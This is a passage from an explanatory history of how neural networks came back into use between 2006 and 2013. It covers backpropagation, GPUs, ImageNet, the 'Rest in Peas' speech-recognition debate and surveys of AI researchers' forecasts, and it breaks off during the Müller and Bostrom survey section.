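# How far experts, journalists and the public lagged behind machine-learning progress in the early 2010s

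## Background: neural networks before 2006, and what it means to lag behind a field

A neural network is a computer program made of layers of simple units. It learns from examples through a training procedure that adjusts the strengths of the connections between units until the program's answers are mostly right. Deep learning is the training of neural networks with many layers. Researchers have built neural networks since the 1950s, and their popularity has risen and fallen more than once. In the early 2000s most people in machine learning, the study of programs that improve from data, considered neural networks outdated, but by 2014 they were the field's main method.

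People learned of this change at different times, and some had made predictions that it overtook. Whether a group was "behind" depends on what the word means and on what the group could have known. Answering either question requires some knowledge of the technology.

### How a neural network learns

In a review for *Nature*, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) describe how to build a neural network that sorts photographs into houses, cars, people and pets. People first collect a large set of photographs and label each one. The network takes in a photograph as a list of numbers that give the brightness of each pixel. Each unit in the first layer multiplies these numbers by its connection strengths, called weights, adds up the products and puts the sum through a simple function. Each later layer does the same with the previous layer's results, and the last layer gives a score for each category.

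Before training, the weights are random, so the scores are meaningless. A formula measures the error, which is how far the scores are from the correct answer. The training procedure works out whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the error, then moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this with fresh batches of photographs until the error stops falling. The researchers then test the network on photographs it wasn't trained on, because a network that had only memorised its examples would be no use on new ones.

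The effect of a weight in an early layer is hard to calculate because the weight influences the error only through all the layers after it. Backpropagation, the standard solution, starts at the last layer and works backwards using the chain rule of calculus. If a tiny increase in a weight raises a unit's output by twice that amount, and an increase in that output raises the error by three times as much, then the error rises six times as fast as the weight, so training should lower the weight. Several groups discovered the method independently in the 1970s and 1980s.

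A convolutional network is a neural network for images that applies the same small filters at every position. A filter might be a five-by-five grid of weights that responds to an edge. Because the network reuses the filter across the whole image, it has only 25 weights to learn, whereas a unit connected to every pixel of a 29-by-29 image would have 841. An edge detector learned in one corner also works everywhere else in the image. Later layers combine edges into shapes and shapes into objects. An ordinary network has no built-in information about which pixels are next to each other. In 2003, the Microsoft researchers Simard, Steinkraus and Platt pointed out in *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis* that an ordinary network would give identical results if it were retrained on images whose pixels had all been scrambled in the same way.

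All this takes a lot of arithmetic, mostly simple multiplications that can be done in any order. That suits a GPU, a graphics chip that does many calculations at once. Manufacturers developed GPUs for video games, and they were inconvenient to use for other work until the chip company Nvidia released its CUDA platform in late 2006. LeCun and colleagues wrote that the first speech networks trained on GPUs could be trained 10 or 20 times faster than before, a speedup that was not available to researchers in the 1990s.

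### The rival method and why researchers preferred it

The usual alternative split the job in two. People chose which measurements to take of an image or sound, such as the directions of the edges in each patch of a photograph, and a simpler learning method then sorted the examples by those measurements. The measurements are called hand-designed features, and designing them took most of the skill. LeCun and colleagues illustrate the need for them with the Samoyed, a white dog that looks rather like a wolf. Two photographs of Samoyeds in different poses may have very little in common pixel by pixel, while a Samoyed and a white wolf in the same pose may match closely. A simple method working on raw pixels will therefore group the dog with the wolf. Good features capture what distinguishes a dog from a wolf and leave out the pose.

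The most popular learning method for such features was the support vector machine. If each photograph had just two measurements, one could plot it as a point on paper, with dogs in one region and wolves in another. Many straight lines might separate them. A support vector machine picks the line that leaves the widest gap to the nearest points on either side, which makes it less likely to fit chance patterns in the training examples. With a thousand measurements, the line becomes a flat boundary in a thousand dimensions, but the principle is the same. A mathematical shortcut called the kernel trick lets the boundary curve by allowing the machine to work as if it had a far larger set of fixed combinations of the measurements, but the machine still cannot learn new layers of features.

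Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto, one of the inventors of backpropagation, acknowledged in a lecture, *The ups and downs of back propagation*, that the rival method, support vector machines, took less expertise to use, gave repeatable results and had a much better theory behind it. Neural networks with several layers, except convolutional networks, did little that was impressive outside toy problems. According to slides by Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues for the same course, *Neural Networks for Machine Learning*, most serious machine-learning researchers had given up on backpropagation by the late 1990s, although psychologists still used it for their models and banks used it to detect credit card fraud.

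Simard and colleagues wrote that neural networks had "fallen out of favor" over the previous five years. They reported that in 2000 the organisers of NIPS (Neural Information Processing Systems), a leading machine-learning conference, had found that having "neural networks" in a paper's title correlated negatively with acceptance, while "support vector machines" correlated positively. Training a network had a reputation as "arcane black magic". In Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee recalls that a Princeton course in the autumn of 2008 still left him with the impression that neural networks were a backwater.

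Many researchers also expected, on theoretical grounds, that training would get stuck in a poor local minimum, a setting of the weights that no small change improves but that is still far from good. Hinton later blamed more mundane problems: computers were thousands of times too slow, labelled data sets were hundreds of times too small, and researchers started their networks with weights so small that the training signal faded on its way back through the layers.

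### Benchmarks and top-5 error

Claims that one method beats another mean little if each laboratory chooses its own test, so researchers compare methods on a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems. MNIST, the benchmark that Simard and colleagues used, has 60,000 handwritten digits for training and 10,000 for testing. A program's score is the share of test digits it gets wrong.

Programs that label photographs are hard to score because one photograph can show several objects. The ImageNet challenge, a yearly contest first held in 2010, asked programs to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, but its organisers could afford only one label per photograph. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a picture labelled "strawberry" that also contains an apple. A program that answers "apple" has made no real mistake. The organisers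 therefore let each program name five categories per photograph and counted the answer as correct if the label was among them. Top-5 error is the share of images whose label is not among the five.

An invented test of four photographs shows how the count works.

| Correct label | The program's five guesses, most confident first | First guess correct? | Label among the five? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strawberry | apple, strawberry, lemon, fig, orange | No | Yes |
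| Samoyed | Samoyed, Pomeranian, Arctic fox, white wolf, husky | Yes | Yes |
| Container ship | dock, crane, container ship, lifeboat, liner | No | Yes |
| White wolf | Samoyed, Arctic fox, husky, Pomeranian, Eskimo dog | No | No |

The label is missing from the five guesses in one case out of four, so the top-5 error is 25%. If only the first guess counted, the error would be 75%. Both figures describe the same program on the same photographs, so a newspaper report that a computer is wrong "one time in four" is ambiguous unless it says how many guesses were allowed. Naming five of the 1,000 categories at random would give a top-5 error of 99.5%.

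### Two ways of being behind

Recognition lag is the time between a result becoming public and a given group speaking or acting as if it knew about the result. Forecast error is the difference between the predicted and actual dates of an achievement. People often confuse the two when they say somebody "didn't see it coming", but the two require different evidence, and a group can have either without the other.

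Forecast error is different from recognition lag, as an invented example shows. In June 2010 a laboratory publishes a program that translates weather bulletins as well as a professional does. In 2005 a society of translators had predicted such a program for 2030. Its members read the paper the week it appears and start advising students to specialise in something else, so their forecast was 20 years out but their recognition lag is close to zero. A government ministry had correctly predicted in 2005 that the program would arrive in 2010. But nobody there reads the journal, and in 2014 the ministry is still hiring staff to translate the bulletins. Its forecast had no error, but its recognition lag is four years.

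Measuring a lag requires a dated result and dated evidence that the group knew of it. The evidence of awareness is less reliable, because people may know of a result and see no reason to mention it, and their silence can be mistaken for ignorance. Measuring a forecast error requires a prediction recorded in advance, about an achievement defined clearly enough to tell when it happened. Such predictions are scarce. Forecast errors include expecting too much too soon as well as expecting too little.

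This report compares neural-network specialists, other AI researchers, journalists, the general public, people worried about the risks of AI, and governments. It separates neural-network specialists from other AI researchers because the two groups had largely separate professional lives. *Between the Booms*, by the historian Thomas Haigh in Communications of the ACM, describes how neural networks revived mostly outside the leading AI departments, under the names of machine learning and deep learning. When the chair of the main European AI conference invited machine-learning specialists onto its programme committee in 2011, few were interested. A result well known at one conference could therefore be new to people at another, and a reporter who followed "artificial intelligence" by name might have missed it.

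Measuring the lag also requires a measure of how fast the field was moving. Benchmark error is the most direct of several candidates. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) treats the ImageNet winner's top-5 error in each year as a fair proxy for progress over the decade. But any such series covers only one task, and it can show little further improvement once the error nears zero. On MNIST, Simard and colleagues had already reached an error of 0.4% in 2003, which left 40 digits out of 10,000 to improve on, and nobody could have inferred the next decade's progress from that figure.

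Computing power is another possible measure of progress. It measures what researchers put in, and more of it does not guarantee a better result, but it shows a change that benchmark tables leave out. Understanding AI reports that a well-known convolutional network from 1998 had 60,000 adjustable weights, while the ImageNet winner of 2012 had 60 million and differed little in design.

Researchers' adoption of deep learning can also be counted. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) reports that deep learning went from none of the entries in the ImageNet challenge in 2010 to nearly all of them in 2014. This is a sensible standard for judging journalists or governments, who could hardly have been expected to move before the experts did. It can't be used to judge whether the experts were late, because it measures when the experts themselves changed their minds.

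### The problem of hindsight

Some of the old doubts about neural networks were sound, though they are easy to dismiss now that we know neural networks succeeded. The statistician Leo Breiman complained that networks trained by backpropagation had become machine learning's current "panacea". Breiman (1995) reported that neural networks at the Mayo Clinic reached 95% accuracy on images of healthy and diseased bones, while crude runs of CART, a much simpler method based on a tree of yes-or-no questions, reached 96%. He was right about those data, and most people at the time had only small data sets.

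The 2003 digit results also show only a small lead for neural networks, even though they come from advocates of the method. In the comparison by Simard and colleagues, the best support vector machine made errors on 0.6% of the test digits. Their convolutional network had the same error rate when they enlarged the training set with shifted, rotated and skewed copies of the digits. It reached 0.4% only with a new kind of elastic distortion, a lead of 20 digits in 10,000. A researcher who saw these results could reasonably have stayed with the method that had the better theory. Hinton, in an interview quoted in Deep Dojo's *A Firsthand History of Deep Learning*, concedes that other methods "did as well or better than neural nets on many problems" in the 1990s.

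The doubt about local minima is harder to judge, because it was a claim about what networks could ever do, and nobody had the machines to test it at scale. It turned out to be largely mistaken. LeCun and colleagues wrote in 2015 that poor local minima are rarely a problem in large networks. Yet in 2007, in a passage reproduced on a Simon Fraser University course page, LeCun and Bengio set out the "common explanation" that training from a random start often appears to get trapped in this way. If two of the method's best-known defenders could still write that in 2007, an outsider who believed it in 2003 had not ignored the evidence. The broader doubt, that networks with many layers were no good for real work, is less excusable, because by the late 1990s a system built around a convolutional network was reading more than 10% of the cheques in the United States.

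Hindsight also affects the accounts of researchers whose methods succeeded. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton wrote that the mainstream had "largely forsaken" convolutional networks until 2012. Jürgen Schmidhuber, who led a rival group in Switzerland, called this misleading in his *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)* and pointed to contests that such networks had won in 2011. Both sides had credit at stake, so statements made at the time are better evidence than later accounts.

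One such statement is a bet that Hinton showed in his lecture. In 1995 Larry Jackel, who headed a research group at Bell Labs, bet that by 2000 there would be a theoretical understanding of why large networks trained by backpropagation worked well on large data sets. Vladimir Vapnik, the leading proponent of support vector machines, bet against him, and also bet that by 2005 nobody would be using such networks at all. Both lost, though few people knew the subject better. Hinton thought the real obstacle was the size of the computers and the data sets, which neither of them had bet on.

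## 2006 to 2011: early deep learning results and who took notice

Hinton blamed neural networks' disappointing results in the 1990s on slow computers and small data sets. If he was right, the networks would improve with faster computers and more data, even without a better theory. They began to improve between 2006 and 2011, in a few laboratories and in largely unrelated fields. Some of the results were impressive, but most people would have heard of them only by attending the relevant conferences.

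### Training one layer at a time

Before 2006, attempts to train networks of more than two or three layers often failed. In Scientific American's *Springtime for AI* (2016), Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal recalls that he and his colleagues got past this limit in 2006 by training the layers one after another.

Researchers call the procedure pretraining. They first train the bottom layer alone, on unlabelled examples, until its outputs capture the main regularities in the data. They then hold that layer fixed, train the second layer on its outputs, and continue upwards. Finally they use labels and backpropagation to adjust all the layers together. When backpropagation starts from random weights, the training signal may fade before it reaches the bottom layers. Pretrained layers already pick out something useful, so a weak signal only has to refine them.

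*Neurons Spike Back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018), a history based partly on interviews with French researchers, credits the term "deep learning" to Hinton in 2006. The term helped advocates of neural networks argue against support vector machines, which they could now call "shallow".

Few people were persuaded at first. Bengio writes that hostility to neural networks made it hard to publish and even to find graduate students willing to work on them. The usual objection was that neural networks "aren't convex". A convex training problem, such as that of a support vector machine, is shaped like a bowl, with a single lowest point. Training a neural network might instead get stuck in a poor local minimum, and many researchers thought it improper to use a method with that risk.

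Cardon and colleagues report that NIPS, the machine-learning conference, refused the group's papers in 2007, so the group organised its own meeting at a Hyatt hotel in Vancouver and drove participants there. Yann LeCun, by then at New York University, gave a talk titled "Who Is Afraid of Non-convex Loss Functions?" He presented results in which neural networks beat support vector machines, and argued that if a method works in practice without a theoretical guarantee, the theory is at fault.

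One interviewee, a computer-vision researcher, said that nobody could publish a paper on neural networks until about 2010. He recalled that staff at his laboratory had to make an effort to eat with LeCun when he visited. LeCun complained that CVPR, a leading computer-vision conference, kept rejecting his work.

These recollections were recorded in 2018, and the claim about publishing can't be literally true. Cardon and colleagues also counted citations and found that work on neural networks had overtaken work on older, rule-based AI by the mid-1990s, so plenty of people were publishing on neural networks somewhere. The interviewee was probably thinking of the few conferences that mattered to his own career.

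### Graphics chips

Pretraining made it possible to train deep networks, but training was still slow. To speed it up, researchers turned to graphics cards (GPUs). Kyoung-Su Oh and Keechul Jung had run a neural network on one by 2004, and Schmidhuber complains in his *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)* that later accounts leave them out. In 2009 Raina and colleagues reported training up to 70 times faster on a GPU, a figure that Cardon and colleagues cite.

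The figure is a best case, and Bengio mentions only a tenfold speedup. Even that matters a lot, because researchers have to find out by trial how many layers a network should have and how large each should be. A laboratory that can make ten attempts in the time of one will find better designs.

Hardly anyone outside the field expected much from this. Timothy B. Lee reports in Understanding AI, citing a New Yorker article by Stephen Witt, that investors disliked Nvidia's CUDA platform. Nvidia's share price had fallen by 70% by the end of 2008, but that is weak evidence about CUDA because most share prices fell in that year's financial crisis. CUDA's download numbers are better evidence. They peaked in 2009 and then declined for three years, while neural-network researchers were finding out what the software could do.

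Nvidia was slow to see the connection between its graphics cards and neural networks. In 2009, Hinton's group used Nvidia's CUDA software to train a network to recognise speech, and Hinton presented the results at a conference later that year. He then wrote to Nvidia that he had just told a thousand machine-learning researchers to buy its cards, and asked for a free one, but the company refused.

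### Speech

Speech recognition was the first large commercial field in which deep networks replaced an established method. A speech recogniser of the period had two main parts. One estimated which sounds the speaker had made, and the other estimated which words were likely to follow each other. The second part kept the program from writing "wreck a nice beach" when somebody said "recognise speech".

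The method speech recognizers used to identify sounds had changed little in two decades. In lecture slides, LeCun (2013) dates the adoption of Gaussian mixture models to the late 1980s, an improved way of training them to the 1990s, and deep neural networks to 2010. A Gaussian mixture model describes each speech sound with a set of bell curves, which show the values that certain measurements of a recording usually take when a person makes that sound. A neural network can do the same job by learning from examples which patterns in the recording distinguish one sound from another, and the part of the recognizer that predicts words can stay the same.

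Hinton took this idea to Microsoft in the summer of 2009. Haigh, in Communications of the ACM, quotes the journalist Cade Metz's account that within months Hinton and two graduate students had matched a system the company had worked on for more than a decade. Another of Hinton's students took the approach to Google, which soon used it on Android phones. Bengio dates the first products to 2012.

In 2009 the new system was only about as accurate as the established one, but three people had built it in a few months, and nobody had yet tried to improve it. The established system's engineers had already made most of the improvements they could think of, so the new system probably had more room to improve. Microsoft and Google could reach this conclusion without a published record because they could compare the systems on their own recordings, which outsiders could not do.

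### Handwritten digits and traffic signs

In 2010 Dan Cireşan and colleagues, who worked with Schmidhuber in Switzerland, set a new record on MNIST, the benchmark of handwritten digits, without pretraining. They trained their network with ordinary backpropagation on distorted copies of the digits, much as Simard and colleagues had done in 2003, but with faster hardware. In *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)*, Schmidhuber takes this to suggest that the hardware had mattered more than the new algorithms.

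He has an interest in saying so, since his rivals did the pretraining work of 2006, but the result supports him. Backpropagation from the 1980s set a record in 2010 once it had enough computing power, so the method had never been as hopeless as people thought. The record was easy to overlook because errors on MNIST were already so rare that even a perfect program would have looked like a tiny improvement.

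The following year the same group won a contest in recognising traffic signs. According to Schmidhuber, the network made about half as many mistakes as people did on the same test. This was the most striking result of the period and the easiest for a journalist to explain. But the task was narrow, because a country has a limited number of traffic signs and their designers chose shapes and colours that are easy to tell apart. A vision researcher could accept the result and still doubt that the method would recognise a strawberry or a Samoyed in an ordinary photograph.

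The Gradient's *Limitations of Deep Learning for Vision, and How We Might Fix Them* describes vision researchers as "fairly skeptical" of deep learning until a neural network won the ImageNet contest in 2012. Convincing them required a test with many more kinds of object and a large enough collection of labelled photographs to train on.

### The making of ImageNet

Fei-Fei Li built that collection without neural networks in mind. She became a professor at Princeton in January 2007. For her doctorate she had assembled Caltech 101, a set of 9,000 images in 101 categories, and had noticed that programs did better when they trained on larger and more varied collections. She had also come across an estimate by the vision scientist Irving Biederman that people recognise roughly 30,000 kinds of object, and she wanted a data set on that scale.

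Understanding AI tells the story from Li's memoir. Li took her categories from WordNet, a database of 140,000 words, and kept about 22,000 nouns for things one can count. She planned to find candidate pictures with Google's image search and pay students to check them, but she and her graduate student Jia Deng calculated that this would take more than 18 years. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people around the world do small tasks for small payments, cut the time to two years and left enough money for three people to look at each picture. The finished collection had 14 million images, more than 200 times as many as MNIST's training set.

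A few months into the project, in 2007, a mentor told Li that she had taken the idea "way too far" and that she should grow with her field instead of leaping ahead of it. One reason for doubt was the labour involved. Many colleagues also thought that the learning methods of the day would not benefit from so many pictures, and for a while the evidence seemed to support that view.

CVPR accepted the ImageNet paper in 2009 but gave it a poster session, so Li had to stand beside a printed poster and hope people would stop to ask about it. To attract more interest, she turned 1.4 million of the images into the ImageNet challenge. Eleven teams took part in 2010. The winner used support vector machines and was, Li writes, only slightly better than other recent work. In 2011 there were fewer entries, and another support vector machine won. It improved only slightly on the 2010 winner and was still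 wrong about a quarter of the time with five guesses per photograph. Li began to wonder whether the critics had been right.

The ImageNet results of 2010 and 2011 showed that more pictures did little for the methods people had entered, none of which was a deep neural network. At the time it was natural to conclude that more pictures would do little for any method. Advocates of neural networks argued, in Cardon and colleagues' summary, that support vector machines work well on small data sets but the calculations become unmanageable as the examples and measurements multiply. If so, ImageNet was poorly suited to the contestants' favourite method and well suited to the neural networks they had abandoned.

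### "Rest in Peas"

In early May 2010, between the first speech results and the first ImageNet contest, Fortner (2010) declared in *Rest in Peas* that speech recognition was dead. He claimed that accuracy had stopped improving in 2001, well short of human performance, and that everyone had been too polite or too hopeful to mention it. The article is an unusually good measure of how far behind an intelligent observer could be, because he gave his evidence and drew a definite conclusion.

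The evidence was substantial. Speech-recognition programs had reached about 80% accuracy on ordinary conversation in 2001, while people manage as much as 98%. Fortner based his statement that computers were ten times more error-prone on the corresponding error rates of 20% and 2%. Carnegie Mellon researchers checked again in 2006 and found no change. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the American agency that ran the tests, had last measured conversational speech in 2002. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had funded much of the work and then moved its money elsewhere.

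Fortner also explained that the basic methods dated from the 1950s and 1960s, and that progress since then had come from faster computers and larger collections of text, which gave better estimates of which words tend to occur together. By 2006 Google had published a collection of a trillion words. But the number of possible sentences is so large, 10<sup>570</sup> on one estimate, that a program will keep encountering combinations it has no statistics for. It then chooses the likelier phrase and often loses the one word that carried the meaning.

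*Rest in Peas* extends its argument to AI in general. People had once expected speech recognition to lead to machine intelligence. Fortner thought a machine would first need something like human understanding before it could transcribe a conversation. He added that attempts to supply this understanding had also failed. Microsoft's MindNet project, which tried to extract the meanings of words from dictionaries and encyclopedias, had closed in 2005.

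The article spread quickly. The *Rest In Peas* thread on Slashdot, a news site popular with programmers, drew 342 comments. *Whatever Happened to Voice Recognition?*, a post on the programming blog Coding Horror, repeated the 80% figure and the claim that more data and computing power had made no difference. The blog EconLog (2010) discussed the article after the economist Tyler Cowen linked to it on Twitter.

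Others objected to the post. *Why We Don't Have HAL 9000...Yet*, a reply in the trade magazine Speech Technology, called it "poorly informed" and compared it to declaring aeronautical engineering dead because airliners can't reach the moon. This defends the usefulness of existing products, not the claim that accuracy was still rising. Gizmodo's *Speech Recognition Isn’t Dead* rejected the headline but called the analysis thorough. A reader named Jeff Foley challenged the post most directly, arguing in a comment on it that progress was continuing. Somebody copied his comment to Reddit, where it became the top-ranked reply.

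Foley was right, because by the time Fortner's article appeared, Hinton and his students had spent the summer of 2009 at Microsoft, and Hinton had described his group's speech results to a large audience of machine-learning researchers. Fortner singled out Microsoft Research as a laboratory that had kept trying longer than most but had given up and no longer had any project aimed at human-level speech recognition. Counting from Hinton's talk, Fortner was about five months behind, or a little more, when he wrote.

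Five months is not long, and it is hard to blame him for it. The official tests had stopped, so he had no public score that could have shown him something had changed. The news was in the machine-learning field, but he had consulted the speech field, where prominent people agreed with him. In a 2009 paper he cites, leading academics, a Microsoft Research scientist and a co-founder of the speech company Dragon Systems proposed studying how the brain processes language and imitating it. If specialists of that standing thought the existing approach had reached its limits, it was reasonable for a writer to report that.

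Fortner drew the wrong conclusion from the plateau. More data and computing power had stopped helping one family of methods, and he treated this as a fact about computers and language. The improvement that followed came from a better way of learning what speech sounds like, not from progress on meaning or grammar. Fortner had assumed that work on sound could yield little more. He had written that the sound alone "doesn't carry enough information for reliable interpretation". This may well be true, but existing programs were far from using all the information it does carry.

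A commenter on EconLog listed further signs that technology was slowing down. One was that chip makers had stopped raising the speed of their processors and were adding more cores (separate calculating units that work side by side) instead. Extra cores helped most software less than faster ones would have, but the work of training a neural network divides easily among many calculating units, and GPUs had hundreds of them.

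### Who was paying attention

Few people took deep learning seriously before 2012, but its supporters included the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which had money from the government and private donors. CIFAR backed a programme led by Hinton, and its members included LeCun, Bengio, Andrew Ng of Stanford and Bruno Olshausen of Berkeley. Bengio credits the programme with the breakthroughs that began in 2005, and Cardon and colleagues describe it as the group's only institutional support in the lean years.

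Industry took up deep learning from 2009, with Microsoft and Google applying it to speech. In KDnuggets' *Interview with Yann LeCun, Deep Learning Expert, Director of Facebook AI Lab* (2014), LeCun said that interest in convolutional networks had revived over "the last 5 years or so". He credited six groups: his own, those of Hinton, Ng, Bengio and Schmidhuber, and the California laboratory of the electronics company NEC. LeCun also gave a talk at NASA on 5 May 2010, within days of Fortner's article. In his slides (LeCun, 2010), he asked whether learning methods could be found that solve complex problems such as vision and speech from end to end, and contrasted such methods with the usual reliance on hand-designed features.

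DARPA's role is less clear. Its retreat from conversational speech is a sign that it had lost interest in the old methods, and nothing in Fortner's account suggests that it was considering a new one.

Universities outside this circle taught what was in their textbooks. The Princeton course that gave Lee the impression in 2008 that neural networks were a backwater was held in the same building where Li's team was assembling ImageNet. Neither the lecturer nor Li had any reason to connect the two subjects. Neural network specialists recognized the progress almost immediately, and a few companies did within months, but most other AI researchers had still not reacted by the end of 2011.

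### Was the doubt reasonable?

Li has said that the winning ImageNet entry of 2012 combined neural networks, a very large data set and GPUs for the first time. A reader of Lee's article in Understanding AI used this to defend the sceptics. He wrote that the conventional wisdom had been right because the components worked only in combination.

This defence is convincing for the years up to 2008, because ImageNet did not yet exist and CUDA was new. The vision researcher whom Cardon and colleagues interviewed remembered LeCun telling his laboratory that he had a ten-layer network that did the same thing as their methods. They asked what was new, since it worked no better than the last one, and LeCun answered that there wasn't enough data. He was correct, but an advocate of a failed method would have said the same, so the laboratory could only wait to see whether he was right.

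From 2009, sceptics of neural networks could less easily argue that nobody had tried combining them with large datasets and GPUs. That argument failed first in speech recognition, where researchers had been collecting recordings for decades. Hinton's group trained neural networks on such recordings using GPUs, and Hinton told a large audience about the work. A speech specialist who heard of the results and still thought neural networks were a dead end in 2010 could no longer make that argument.

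In vision, the three components were all available by 2010. Convolutional networks were two decades old, anyone could buy the graphics cards, and the ImageNet contest supplied the photographs. The equipment was also inexpensive, and the team that won in 2012 used two Nvidia cards sold for video games. Yet two contests passed before anyone entered a deep network. The doubters can't be excused on the grounds that nobody had combined the components, because they could have done it themselves.

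However, an earlier attempt might have done worse. Bengio reports that his colleagues found a better kind of unit for very deep networks only in 2011, and that they learned to add random noise during training, which made networks more reliable on new examples. One person interviewed by Cardon and colleagues stressed how much obscure programming it took to make two graphics cards work together. A 2009 network without these improvements, trained on ImageNet in 2010, could have finished in the middle of the field and reinforced the prevailing doubts about the method.

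It seems fair to separate what researchers believed from how they acted on it. A vision researcher in 2010 had decent grounds to expect a neural network to perform worse than other methods, but that did not justify rejecting papers because the method lacked a guarantee of convexity, or discouraging students from testing it. Convolutional networks had been reading cheques for American banks since the 1990s, so a method could clearly be useful without that guarantee.

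Researchers also had no good way to see how fast neural networks and the computation used to train them were growing. The number of units in neural networks has doubled about every 2.4 years, according to a 2016 textbook that Cardon and colleagues cite. The number of weights in the best-known convolutional networks grew faster, from 60,000 in 1998 to 60 million in 2012. That is a doubling about every 17 months, although two networks chosen for their fame are a poor sample. Around 2010, researchers do not seem to have had a running series for either network size or training computation. They followed benchmark scores, which had stopped improving in speech recognition and had little room left to improve in digit recognition.

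Even researchers who expected learned features to replace hand-designed ones underestimated how fast it would happen. In an interview that Alibaba Cloud reposted, LeCun described a talk he gave in August 2011 at a computer vision symposium at MIT. He predicted that within five years, by 2016, everyone in the field would let their programs learn features instead of designing them by hand. David Lowe, who had invented SIFT, one of the most widely used sets of hand-designed features, said the same. Nearly all the entries in the ImageNet contest used deep learning by 2014, and LeCun admitted that he had not expected the change to happen so fast.

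## 2006 to 2013: what AI researchers said they expected

LeCun and Lowe's August 2011 prediction covered the next five years of computer vision. The surveys of AI researchers from these years were about a much broader question, usually when machines would be able to do everything, or nearly everything, that people can. They are the best record of what researchers outside the neural-network groups expected, though the samples are small and few of the questions concerned neural networks.

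### A vote at Dartmouth

In July 2006 Dartmouth College held a conference called AI@50, fifty years after the summer workshop there that gave artificial intelligence its name. The organisers asked the audience to vote on the earliest date at which machines would be able to "simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence". Of the 123 people who voted, 50 (41%) chose "more than 50 years", another 50 chose "never", and only nine expected it within 25 years. The organisers never published the results, but the philosophers Müller and Bostrom (2016) printed a selection in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*.

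Hinton spoke that day, in the same year as the first pretraining results. The programme (Dartmouth College, 2006) lists a lecture on network models by him and his Toronto colleague Simon Osindero straight after lunch. Later that afternoon the inventor Ray Kurzweil argued that within 25 years a machine would pass the Turing test, in which a computer has to pass for a person in conversation. It is unclear whether the audience voted before or after these talks, but most of them did not expect human-level machines in their working lives.

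The first question's wording probably made voters look more pessimistic than they were. On the same day, the organisers also asked when people would understand the brain's architecture well enough to create a machine simulation of human thought. Only 14% of 110 voters said never, and 46% said within 50 years, compared with 19% on the first question. The two questions are too similar to explain this gap unless the phrase "every aspect" in the first put people off. AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* (2014), a page from a research project that collects forecasts about AI, reports a suggestion that some voters took the phrase to include consciousness. It also notes that many voters were probably students. DARPA had paid for 25 young researchers to attend.

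### Three small surveys, 2009 to 2012

Later surveys asked each person to name the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of human-level AI. The surveyors usually reported the median, the middle answer when sorted by year, because a few answers like the year 3000 can pull an average far into the future.

*How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) reports a survey of 21 people at AGI-09, a conference held in Washington in March 2009. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, the term used by a small minority of researchers who were trying to build human-level AI directly. Eleven of the 21 were in universities, including six doctoral students, and one was a patent attorney. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, their median dates for a machine that passes the Turing test were 2020, 2040 and 2075. When some participants asked which version of the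 test was meant, the surveyors told them to imagine an hour's conversation, because a chatbot might pass a five-minute test by trickery.

The survey also asked which technical approach would lead to AGI. The options included neural networks, probability theory, evolutionary learning and a large hand-coded store of knowledge. Probability theory did best, but no technique had strong support from more than a few people. Most of the 21 respondents wanted a design that combined many approaches.

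Most respondents also did not think that an extra $100 billion a year would bring their predicted dates forward much. Several thought it would slow the work down. They believed that AGI needed theoretical breakthroughs from a few able people, and cited, among other examples, Japan's Fifth Generation project, a well-funded programme of the 1980s that had failed. In hindsight they underrated what money could buy, since neural networks improved largely through bigger data sets and faster chips. But they had no selfish reason to play down the value of funding, because they would have been among the first to benefit from it.

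*How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011), the journal version of the survey, stresses that participants disagreed strongly about the timing and order of the milestones. One respondent thought a machine might pass a school exam for nine-year-olds through advances in language processing, "without actually creating an AI as intelligent as a third-grade child".

A second survey took place on 16 January 2011 at a machine intelligence conference run by the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre concerned with large risks to humanity. Sandberg and Bostrom collected 35 forms, a response rate of about 41% (*Machine Intelligence Survey*, 2011). Respondents estimated when machines would be able to replace people in "virtually all cognitive tasks", including those that need scientific creativity, common sense or social skills. The median dates were 2028 for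 a 10% chance, 2050 for a 50% chance and 2150 for a 90% chance. Eight respondents worked in AI and robotics and another eight in computer science and engineering. The rest came from philosophy, other academic subjects and business.

Sandberg and Bostrom also asked people to name a milestone that would convince them human-level AI was less than five years off. Nine of the 24 replies involved an artificial animal, from a mouse to an ape, often a complete simulation of its brain. One reply was about recognising objects and none was about transcribing speech, the two areas in which neural networks were about to make their largest gains. The respondents may still have been right, because a program can label photographs very well and be far from doing everybody's job. But if they were watching for these milestones, they would have paid little attention to a better speech recogniser.

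The only question on the form that would be settled soon was whether IBM's program Watson would beat the human champions of the television quiz *Jeopardy!* the following month. The median respondent gave Watson a 64.5% chance, and it won. The median respondent therefore thought the correct outcome was more likely, but a single quiz can't establish whether the group was good at forecasting.

Alexander Kruel, who wrote for the community blog LessWrong, interviewed 37 people by email in 2011 and 2012, including Schmidhuber. He asked when they expected AI that was roughly as good as people, "or better, perhaps unevenly", at science, mathematics, engineering and programming, and he asked about the risk of extinction. AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* (2014) reports that 20 of the 37 gave full numerical answers, with medians of 2025, 2035 and 2070. The 2035 median, for an even chance, is the earliest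 in any of the surveys. Kruel also set a lower bar, because his definition didn't require social skills or the ability to do a trade. Of the 27 people whose answers were detailed enough for a later collection of forecasts, ten worked on AGI and 13 on other kinds of AI.

### Müller and Bostrom's survey

The largest survey to ask for probabilities began in November 2012, a few weeks after the ImageNet result. Müller and Bostrom wrote to 549 people in four groups, and 170 of them (31%) replied. They coined the term "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) for a machine "that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a ...", partly because "artificial intelligence" and "singularity" would have linked the questionnaire to particular camps.

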